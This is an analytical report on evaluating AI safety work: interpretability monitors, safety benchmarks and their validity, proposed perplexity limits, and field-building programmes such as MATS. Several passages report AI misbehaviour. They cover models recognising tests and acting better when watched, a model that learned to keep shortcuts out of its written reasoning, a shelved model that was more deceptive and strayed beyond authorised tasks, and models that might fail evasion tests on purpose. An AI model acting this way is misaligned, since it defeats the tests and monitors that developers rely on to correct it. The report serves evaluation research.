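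The two kinds of interpretability need different evaluations. A team that builds a monitor can say beforehand what it should catch, and an evaluator can test it on known cases and count misses and false alarms. Researchers who want to understand how models think often can't name their outcomes in advance. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that this is true of the most important breakthroughs, and that asking for a theory of change steers scientists away from them. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world.

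That is a good reason to evaluate basic research by collecting outcomes repeatedly instead of using a fixed list of results. But Newton's case, like Brazil's AIDS programme, was chosen as an example because it succeeded, so a funder can't use it to estimate how often open-ended research succeeds.

### From one model to the next

AI companies release new models often, and each one is a repeatability test of their alignment work. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI's staff had just been through the same process with GPT-6 Astra, but that experience did not guarantee success with the next version.

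This one failure doesn't prove that the work is complex, just as an early rocket explosion wouldn't prove that rocketry is. A company may also fail more models because its tests have become stricter. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but that alone doesn't show whether its researchers had understood the problem or had just trained a model that happened to pass. The most useful evidence would be a record of each fault, its correction, and whether the correction worked on later models without further adjustment.

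Passing the tests doesn't prove success either. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes how OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but the problem became clear only when users complained. After a successful test, the next case for an evaluator to study is therefore the same model in ordinary use, where people ask it things that no tester thought of.

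### The case for ordinary engineering

Many people in the field expect alignment to improve the way other technology does, through testing and repair. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* points out that nearly all progress in deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, has come from experiments and rough fixes rather than sophisticated theory, and predicts the same for alignment. A comment on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that progress has been smooth so far and that several predictions of disaster were wrong. On this view, developers already have models that are fairly capable and very well aligned, and can use them to monitor the next generation.

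The events at OpenAI and Google partly support this. OpenAI caught a bad model in testing before its release, and Google learned something useful from an accident in a small training run, both without needing a complete theory of how models work.

Snowden recommends iteration for complex problems too, so a developer who runs many small experiments hasn't shown that alignment is ordinary engineering. That depends on whether the lessons from one model still hold for the next.

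Either way, testing and repair depend on developers noticing a failure, surviving it and having time to correct it. The discussion of *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* lists what would have to be true for AI much more capable than people. Getting such a system to accept correction would have to be fairly easy, AI would have to advance slowly enough for researchers to test their methods, and the results would have to carry over from the laboratory to the real world. The post disputes Hubinger's optimism about the easy case, arguing that governments and developers may not take the danger seriously enough to do even simple work.

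The first condition looks the weakest at present. Google's model learned to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning, and newer models can do more without written reasoning. Using current models to monitor later ones will help only if the monitors can detect the failures. Suppose that each generation has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw that the previous generation fails to detect. After ten generations, the chance of at least one undetected flaw is about 40%. The danger is smaller if later monitors can find what earlier ones missed, but it may be larger if a flawed model helps to train its successors.

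### One technique from laboratory to product

Natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, have already moved from research into the testing of a commercial model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training them on three Claude models. At each step, a language model represents what it is processing as a long list of numbers called an activation. One copy of the model turns an activation into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

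Building the tool is complicated work. It takes experts, but the same method worked on all three models, and the descriptions became more informative during training. The researchers released their code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so other teams can try to repeat the result. The main weakness is that training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description can help to rebuild the numbers and still contain wrong details.

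The next stage was an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the tool helped diagnose several safety-relevant behaviours. It also revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This matters for the repeatability test because a model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently when it isn't being evaluated.

The audit was complex in a way that the training was not. Auditors can repeat the procedure on another model, but they can't list beforehand what they will find, and what they learn about Opus 4.6 may not be true of its successor. The researchers presented their findings as case studies and checked them with independent methods, which is close to process tracing. They also tested the tool on a model known to be misaligned, where AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it. That comparison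 supports the tool in general, while the case studies support particular claims about one model.

The last stage is a monitor that runs while people use the product. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now bases monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. As long as staff only read the alarms, monitoring is still a complicated problem, and an evaluator can measure the monitor's error rate. It becomes a complex problem when developers use the alarms to decide how to train the next model, because the monitor then influences what it measures.

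Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times in a month and the monitor catches 80 cases. Developers retrain the model until the alarms fall to 8 a month. If the monitor still catches 80% of cases, 10 remain. But if the training removed only the kinds of misbehaviour that the monitor can detect, the 20 cases the monitor missed are still there, and the total is 28. The alarm count is 8 in both situations, so to tell them apart, developers need a second monitor that works differently and that they never use in training.

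## Benchmark building

A monitor that developers never train against stays useful because nothing has pushed the model to get around it. Few benchmarks keep that advantage, because researchers publish them so that developers will try to do well on them, and good scores bring customers and prestige. Even if a benchmark's scores are a fair guide to models at first, they may be a poor one a year later.

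It takes six steps for a benchmark to make AI safer. Researchers write and check the tasks, score the answers, run the models, and show that the score reflects the property they care about. Developers then have to use the benchmark, and the systems they release have to become safer because of it. The repeatability test gives different answers for different steps:

| Step | Does success carry over to the next benchmark or model? | Category |
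|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking tasks | Yes, for a team with the right expertise | Complicated, or simple if the questions are routine |
| Scoring answers | Yes with an answer key, but a judge's marks need checking | Simple or complicated |
| Running the models | Yes, if everyone uses the same setup | Simple |
| Showing that the score measures the intended property | Usually, because the same statistical checks work again | Complicated |
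| Adoption by developers | Often not, because developers and models react to the test | Complex |
| Effect on the safety of released systems | Often not, because it depends on those reactions | Complex |

Published cases support most of this table, but they also show that reactions to a test can spoil the earlier steps.

### Tasks, scores and runs

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences and found 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models. A team of 29 specialists recorded how each benchmark worked. About 43% of the benchmarks included tasks that researchers had written by hand, about as many reused tasks from older benchmarks, and 31% included tasks written by a language model.

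Four in five benchmarks scored at least some answers by looking for an exact match with a key, which is simple. About one in six used a language model as a judge, which someone then has to check. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. Sharing a scoring format made two benchmarks' rankings more alike, and this effect was about twice as large as the effect of sharing a subject. It was larger still when the researchers compared benchmarks that used a model as judge with all the others.

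Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. This omission is serious but easy to fix. If a model can answer 80% of all possible questions of some kind, its score on a random 1,000 of them will usually fall between 77.5% and 82.5%. A two-point gain may therefore be due to chance.

Small differences in how the models are run can change the result, even though this looks like the most routine step. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those of HELM, a large earlier study. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where the form of the answer mattered, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first and Desai's team had not. Both averages are rough because the two studies had only three models in common. This is still a simple problem, because it can be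 solved by writing down one setup and using it every time.

### What a score measures

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the property it claims to measure. Of the 445 benchmarks reviewed, 78% defined that property, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, because people disagree about what counts as "harmless". Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-life tasks, and only 53% offered any evidence of validity. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers separately agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

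Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly valid as a test of "reasoning", because the problems also test reading. Models did significantly worse on a fresh set of similar questions written by other researchers. The models' training data probably included some of the original questions, or close copies. The benchmark's popularity helped to spread its questions, which makes this an early case of a later step damaging an earlier one.

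For safety benchmarks, the main worry is that they measure general ability instead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave that name to the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress in safety. They tested for it in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks.
2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best separated the models. This single number captured about 71% of the variation.
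3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order as the capability score.

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two benchmarks of how well models satisfy human preferences, had correlations of 79% and 62% with general capabilities. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 68% with one another, so on this measure the two alignment benchmarks were hard to tell apart from ordinary capability tests.

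The estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few models. Given sampling error alone, the true figure for Chatbot Arena could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%. A high correlation also has more than one possible explanation, because the companies that can afford the most capable models can also afford the most safety training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't guarantee quality. For example, a benchmark that scored models at random would show no correlation with capability.

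Desai and colleagues took the question further two years later. One example from their results is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. In one of its questions, the model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report this score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

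A model's knowledge can also make its score misleadingly low. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model predicts from personal details, including race and gender, whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Its score falls if its predictions differ between groups. A model that has learned how unequal incomes are may therefore look less fair than one that has not.

Some safety benchmarks passed the same checks. Researchers noticed that a model can score well on refusing harmful requests by refusing nearly everything, so they built separate benchmarks for over-refusal. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores for refusal tended to have low scores for over-refusal, as the designers intended. Their overall results were also similar for models from before and after October 2024. The same method worked on both sets of models, which is good evidence that checking validity is a complicated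 problem rather than a complex one.

### How quickly scores rise

Capability benchmarks now wear out in about a year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Reasoning in unfamiliar environments | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (November 2026) |
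| CORE-Bench | Reproducing the results of published research | About 20% (2024) | Saturated 15 months later |

The FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), and the later score is for a revised version of the test. The ARC Prize Foundation reported the early ARC-AGI-3 scores when it launched the test. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the foundation's November results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The CORE-Bench figures come from an article that the Chinese website 53AI republished.

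The same model produced both ARC-AGI-3 results, but it scored almost 30 points higher with OpenAI's version of the setup. Running the models is therefore no longer a simple step when developers can choose how to do it.

The percentages don't show how much the models improved. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like the degrees on a thermometer. Going from 5% to 15% on FrontierMath may have taken more progress than going from 50% to 97%.

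Fast saturation alone does not make benchmark building complex. If benchmarks regularly saturate within 15 months, a funder can plan to pay for a successor when the first one appears. These three are well known partly because their scores rose so fast, though, and others may last longer. Explaining why a score rose is harder. A model may have become better at mathematics in general, or its developers may have trained it on problems like the ones in the test. If the first explanation is right, a capability benchmark has measured what it was meant to measure. Scores on a safety benchmark may also rise because the model has learned what the examiners want to see.

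Safety benchmarks have no equally clear record of saturation. Desai and colleagues excluded four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median one, but they don't trace how the scores reached that point. Rising scores would also be hard to interpret, because a model that refuses every request can get full marks for refusal as soon as the benchmark is released.

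The closest parallel is in tests of dangerous capabilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete without supervision. According to a 53AI article, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the upper limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A safety team that relies on such a test stops getting warnings once models exceed its limit, which is when they are most capable.

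### After developers adopt a benchmark

Developers can publish a benchmark score, train the model to improve it, or make a decision depend on it, and these uses affect safety differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks that make decisions depend on test results. In these frameworks, a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. The developer also sets out how test results will affect development and release.

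Some of the tests behind these decisions are small controlled trials. Novices attempt the main steps of a simulated attack, some with access to the model and some without, and the evaluators compare their success. This measures how much difference access to the model makes, whereas a list of biology questions tests only the model's knowledge.

Benchmark scores can affect which models companies release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly in alignment tests, and an evaluator could use process tracing to find out whether the company would have released it without those results. If a company's framework contains a fixed rule and the company always follows it, the link between score and decision is almost simple. The link becomes complex when the company can change the rule, the test or the model until the result is acceptable.

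Training towards the score is riskier, because a developer can satisfy the measure and miss its purpose, like the nurses who met their target in the prosperous districts. This can happen unintentionally, as when Google's accidental penalty taught a model to leave shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

A model that recognises when it is being tested can also make a benchmark misleading, even if its questions stay the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary cases, but recognises 80% of test questions as tests and always behaves well when it does. The benchmark records misbehaviour in 2% of cases. If the next version misbehaves just as often in ordinary cases but recognises 95% of test questions, the benchmark figure falls to 0.5%, and the developer can report that misbehaviour is down by three quarters.

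Evaluators can't rely on a model's output to show that it has recognised a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.6. Their translation tool partly solves this. An evaluator can use it to separate the cases where the model seems to suspect a test from the rest, and report the misbehaviour rate for each group. In the example, the rate would be near zero in the first group and 10% in the second. But the tool can be wrong, and the groups may differ in other ways, since the most artificial questions are probably both the easiest to recognise as tests and the easiest to answer well.

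Questions from real conversations are harder to recognise as tests, which is another reason for more benchmarks to use complete tasks from real life, as few do now. Later models may still recognise them. Validity checks work well on models that don't react to being tested. When models do react, whether a test still works depends on each new model's ability to recognise it, so the validity of a safety benchmark can become a complex problem.

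### When a measure becomes a limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Companies would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

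Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. If the model gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often report its logarithm, which they call the loss. They measure it after pretraining, which trains the model on a large body of text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it on tasks using rewards.

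Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan praised OpenAI for publishing its data and shared Anthropic's own, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Loss misses whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index that the research group Epoch AI maintains:

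| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) describes the same pattern over a longer period. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, although a change in how the models split text may have distorted the comparison.

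Companies could also make a model's perplexity worse on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. It would be harder to catch a company that took a model with a perplexity of 8 and made it give one word in every hundred a probability of one in 10⁵⁰. This would raise its perplexity to about 25, although it would predict the other 99 words as well as before.

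Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

How much a limit would slow progress is partly an empirical question. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% of the overall pace (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

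Ivanov has good reason to doubt that the estimate would hold under a limit, since none of the models' developers was working under one. If perplexity were capped, companies would put their best researchers and most of their computers to work on everything else, and the 52% might rise. The relationship between loss and capability had already shifted once, when reinforcement learning became important. A limit would turn a complicated problem, in which Ivanov's simple formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, into a complex one.

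Kaplan proposes tracking three more things: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These cover much of what loss leaves out, but companies could manipulate them too. A company could finish a model's training after the official test, and a model that recognises a test of evasion could fail it deliberately. Kaplan also wants independent auditors inside the companies, which would help more with training after the test than with deliberate failure.

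The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" from the start and listed the proposal's neglect of later training as one of its difficulties. Larsen and colleagues agree with much of the criticism but would still adopt a limit on perplexity if a competent outsider judged compliance and companies could amend the rule as they found loopholes. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly if the limit ended. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would give at least as much attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

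An evaluator would treat the first limit as a probe. Everyone would agree beforehand on what counts as failure, companies would try the limit for a fixed period, and auditors would record how each company changed its training.

### A plan for evaluating BBQ

BBQ is a good benchmark to evaluate because companies already use it and its main weakness is known. The numbers in this plan are illustrative.

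| Step | Indicator | Method | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Share of questions with a wrong or disputed answer | Two reviewers check a random sample separately | Stop after 300 questions without a fault; otherwise repair the set and draw a new sample |
| Scoring | Share of replies that the program misreads | People mark a random sample by hand | Stop after 300 replies without a misreading; repeat if the answer format changes |
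| Running | Difference between two teams' scores for the same model | Both teams follow one written setup | Stop when the difference is no larger than chance would produce |
| Measurement | Extra errors on questions that involve a stereotype | Twin questions without one; comparison with other benchmarks | Stop using accuracy as evidence about bias if both checks point to reasoning |
| Adoption | Decisions that depend on the score; gap between public and unpublished questions | Release documents, interviews and process tracing | Replace the public questions if the gap exceeds chance for two releases in a row |
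| Effect | Share of biased answers in ordinary use | Two copies of a model, only one developed with BBQ as a target | Stop when the result rules out either no benefit or the smallest benefit worth the cost |

A results chain is enough for the first three rows. Money pays for reviewers, reviewers find faulty questions, and sound questions with a fixed setup give scores that another team can reproduce. If more than 1% of the questions were faulty, reviewers who checked 300 would have less than a 5% chance of finding no faults. A funder can monitor this chain with a few counts, without a comparison group.

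The chain fails at the fourth row, because a perfectly reproducible score may still measure reasoning rather than bias. To check this, the evaluator can write a second version of each question without the stereotype, for example by asking which of two men who go to the gym is strong. If a model gets 12% of the original questions wrong and 10% of the second versions, bad reasoning probably explains most of its errors and bias at most a small part. Desai and colleagues have published their data, so the evaluator can repeat their comparison with other benchmarks fairly easily. BBQ has a separate bias score, which companies report less often. The evaluator should run the same checks on it before recommending it as a replacement.

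To evaluate a benchmark's adoption, the evaluator should keep some questions unpublished. If a model gets 98% on 1,000 public questions and 93% on 1,000 unpublished ones of the same difficulty, chance could explain only about two points of the gap, so the developer has probably trained on the public questions or very similar ones. The evaluator should also ask staff at each company what they would have done with a worse score. If nobody can name a decision that would have changed, better questions won't make the company's models safer.

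The test in the last row is the most expensive. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are biased in ordinary use, and working towards a better BBQ score reduces this to 0.8%. Raters would have to read about 35,000 conversations from each copy of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result would also apply to only one generation, because the next model might respond to the same target by learning to recognise BBQ's questions. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison on a small scale with each new model. If the result is the same for several generations, this step has turned out to be complicated rather than complex, and the developer can replace the experiment with occasional checks.

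## Building the field of AI safety

A developer can repeat the BBQ experiment with each new model, but the full results of a fellowship may not appear for decades. *Building the field of AI safety* recommends field-building as a career and says that it has no standard role. Some field-builders write and teach courses, while others match newcomers with mentors. MATS, a large fellowship programme, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers for 10 to 12 weeks.

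The six diagnostic questions have different answers for different parts of such a programme. The classification below is new, since MATS doesn't sort its work this way.

| Part | Main answers to the questions | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Running the course or fellowship | One organisation pays stipends, finds housing and follows a timetable, and can do the same next time | Mostly simple |
| Selecting participants | It takes expert judgement, and predictions about individuals are poor, but one cohort turns out much like the next | Complicated |
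| Mentoring | The mentor needs skill, time and a suitable fellow, but a good mentor can usually succeed again | Complicated |
| Placing people in jobs | Success depends on employers, funders and rival programmes, and the skills they want change | Complicated, or complex when the job market reacts |
| Changing the field's size, norms and influence | Participants recruit others, found organisations and change their minds, so nobody can list the results beforehand | Complex |

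The best evidence is about selecting fellows. MATS (2026) found that applications to its programme explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three cohorts. The average rating still stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts. A competent team can therefore expect another good cohort without knowing which fellows will do best. However, the ratings may be stable partly because mentors always give similar marks.

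In the same analysis, a coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them, and the author recommends relying on it less. That may be a mistake, because mentors rated only the people they admitted. An applicant who got in with a low coding score probably had some other strength, which can hide the test's value. To find out whether it did here, an evaluator would need results for some rejected applicants.

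Job placement is less stable. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the skills they needed, but such answers can go out of date quickly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatures and comments on an open letter, quotes Alex Cloud of Anthropic, who was still writing code a year earlier but now gives Claude high-level instructions instead. A fellowship that taught mainly coding might have found it much harder to place its graduates in 2026 than in 2024.

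### A results chain for research careers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published cost-effectiveness models of several field-building programmes, some of which it ran. The models set out an unusually explicit results chain, in which money pays for places, some participants become researchers, and the researchers do useful work.

CAIS measures that work in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is about making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. For each participant, the formula is:

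QARYs = *s* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *v*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *s* is the weight for the type of job and *a* is ability. The other terms change over a 60-year career: the share of full-time hours spent on research (*h*), the relevance of the topic (*r*), productivity compared with the person's peak (*p*), the value of later research compared with research today (*v*), and the chance of still working in AI (*q*). CAIS calculates the total with and without the programme, takes the difference, and divides it by the cost.

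A scientist has a job weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. CAIS discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay because it thinks early work does more to shape a growing field.

In CAIS's simplest example, $200,000 supports 10 undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and would then do relevant research for 58 years, starting in two years. Without the programme, they would work on something irrelevant to safety. The benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 QARYs per $1 million. This calculation doesn't discount later research. With a discount rate of 20% a year, the 58 years are worth only about 2.9 years of research today, which reduces the benefit to about 3 QARYs per $1 million.

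For real programmes, CAIS started with similar assumptions and then replaced them in stages:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs with simple assumptions | After adding career chances and job weights | After adding ability and topic | After adding productivity, people leaving AI and delay | Final QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for school students | $9 million | 130 | 350 | 3,100 | 43 | 4.7 |
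| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 64 | 90 | 340 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 180 | 170 | 980 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 28 | 130 | 900 | 17 | 340 |

For comparison, CAIS estimated that paying an exceptionally able scientist to do relevant research for a year would produce 170 QARYs per $1 million. Its estimates for professional programmes were higher, at 390 for a contest, 3,300 for a conference workshop, and 29,000 for a social event at the same conference. The last figure is so high because the event cost only $5,200.

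CAIS describes most of the inputs as first-pass guesses and wants the models to support decisions rather than determine them.

### Changing one assumption

The models don't count the people whom participants later recruit. Suppose every two participants in a student programme recruit one equally good person two years later, and these recruits go on to recruit others at the same rate. Because of the delay, each recruit is worth 0.8², or 0.64, times as much as an original participant. Counting all later recruits then multiplies the programme's benefit by 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.64), or about 1.47.

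The four student programmes stay in the same order because their estimates all rise by the same proportion. But the student group's estimate rises from 140 to about 210 QARYs per $1 million, which overtakes the directly funded scientist if the scientist recruits nobody. The summer course could overtake the student group only if its participants recruited about 1.35 people each and the student group's participants recruited none. The sum grows without limit above about 1.6 recruits each, so the evaluator would then have to include the number of available jobs, as in the earlier feedback calculation.

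Participants may also go on to make AI more capable instead of safer. If two of every ten research years that a student programme adds go to capabilities work, and each cancels out one year of safety research, the net benefit falls from ten years to six. The student group then drops to about 85 QARYs per $1 million, half the figure for the scientist, while the stipends drop to about 200 and stay ahead. But if each year of capabilities work cancels out more than four years of safety research, all four programmes do harm, and the stipends do the most harm per dollar.

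Atlas therefore still ranks low among the four programmes that add research years after any change that affects them all alike. Such a change could alter the comparison with direct funding, and even whether the benefit is positive or negative depends on how harmful capabilities work is.

Some inputs are too small to measure. CAIS's contest was about trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. CAIS assumed that half of the relevant research by scientists, professors and PhD students who entered was already about trojans, and that the contest raised this share by about one percentage point. An evaluator would need to follow about 39,000 researchers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51%, but the contest probably had a few hundred entrants.

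The conclusion about the social event is safer, because the event would still match direct funding even if the estimate were 170 times too high. But a funder can't spend $1 million on one such event, and CAIS expects social events to be harder to expand than workshops or contests.

### What evaluations have found

Evaluators have checked some of these inputs by following participants. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor. Its organisers commissioned Holton and Yagudin's (2024) *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*. Yagudin and another director of Arb Research had attended the camp, though Holton investigated independently.

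Only 24 people, about 10% of all participants, answered the survey. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in starting their alignment work. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else. Holton and Yagudin therefore also looked up the careers of 101 people from three camps. They found 21 who had published on AI only after the camp, not counting their camp projects, and judged that the camp had plausibly changed the careers of 8.

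Holton and Yagudin estimated from this that 5 to 10% of participants become AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. Sampling error alone makes the range wider, since 8 out of 101 is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15%. The study also had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that some of these people might have entered the field anyway.

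Holton later converted the result into QARYs, the unit CAIS uses. At $30,000 per researcher, and assuming ten QARYs each, the camp produces 333 QARYs per $1 million, which looks similar to CAIS's figures. With CAIS's 20% discount, however, even an endless career that starts today is worth only about 4.5 QARYs, before any adjustment for ability or topic. At that value per researcher, the camp would produce about 150 QARYs per $1 million.

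In 2024, 72 people from the first four MATS programmes replied to one of its alumni surveys, a response rate of 46%. According to MATS, 78% of them were doing alignment research, either in a job or independently, and 1.4% were working on AI capabilities. The share of all alumni of those programmes doing alignment research would be 36% if none of the people who didn't reply were doing it, and 90% if all of them were. Respondents also said that 78% of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but these answers are guesses.

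MATS received 123 replies to a later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, but does not give a response rate. In the cohorts tabulated, about 64% of respondents had published something since the fellowship. The share is lower in the newest cohorts, which have had less time to publish. The employment figures need checking, because about 95% of the same respondents are listed as working for an AI safety organisation and about 81% as working for a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap heavily or there is a coding error. MATS warns that successful alumni are more likely to reply and treats the results as an upper bound.

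In a smaller follow-up of a clearly defined group, MATS reports that 75% of 36 fellows who stayed for a four-month extension in 2024 had published their results in some form about five months after it ended. They had already done one stage of the programme, so they might well have published without the extension.

Several programmes can also claim the same success. One reader of the Arb Research evaluation had attended the camp, an online course and two rounds of MATS. The camp lists Apollo Research, a safety organisation, among those its alumni founded, and a MATS alumnus said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. Adding the two claims would count Apollo twice.

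### Rejected applicants and lotteries

None of these evaluations compares participants with similar people who didn't take part, though rejected applicants are an obvious comparison group. Kidd, who helps run MATS, says that many rejected applicants are very proficient, and that without the program junior researchers would apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. The right comparison is therefore with what good applicants do when they aren't accepted, rather than with doing nothing.

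Economists often use an admission cut-off to estimate a programme's effect. If a fellowship admits everyone who scores 70 or more, applicants with 69 and 71 are probably very similar, so a sudden jump in later success at 70 is probably due to the fellowship. An admission lottery is in effect a randomised trial of everyone in the draw. Economists who used both methods in New York City found that schools with the top official grade improved pupils' maths scores, but by much less than a simple comparison suggested.

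MATS's existing cut-off is in the wrong place for measuring the effect of being admitted. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. The 600 or so with the highest scores went on to a stage where mentors could rank them, and about 120 got offers. Mentors hardly ever ranked the people who had only just reached that stage. If 5% of applicants just above the line get a place, and a place raises someone's chance of working in AI safety by 15 percentage points, then crossing the line raises that chance by only 0.75 points. An evaluator would need about 70,000 applicants on each side to detect that difference. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also describes three ways for applicants below the line to advance, which would further weaken the comparison.

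A lottery for the last places would work better. The 2026 cohort had 63 people on its waiting list, about as many as the lower-ranked half of those who got offers. Mentors could choose 60 fellows outright, and a lottery could give the other 60 places to half of the next 120 candidates. Three cohorts would then produce 180 winners and 180 losers. A good chance of detecting a rise from 45% to 60% in the share who later work in AI safety requires about 170 people in each group, which MATS could reach within a year because it now runs three fellowships annually.

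The lottery would measure the effect on borderline candidates, the people an expanded programme would admit, but not on the strongest applicants, who may gain more from a good mentor or might have succeeded without one.

It could also exaggerate the benefit to the field. If jobs are limited, a winner may take one that a loser would otherwise have had. Holton and Yagudin raise the related problem that extra researchers won't advance the field if the real shortage is of money to pay them.

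### Rough estimates and slow effects

CAIS defends rough models because funders have to choose between programmes anyway, and numbers help them see why they disagree. CAIS's discount rate makes one research year today worth about six in eight years' time. Someone who thinks that research becomes 20% more valuable each year would consider a year today worth less than a quarter of a year in eight years' time. Two people with these views could argue for a long time about whether to fund students or professionals without noticing that they disagree because of their discount rates.

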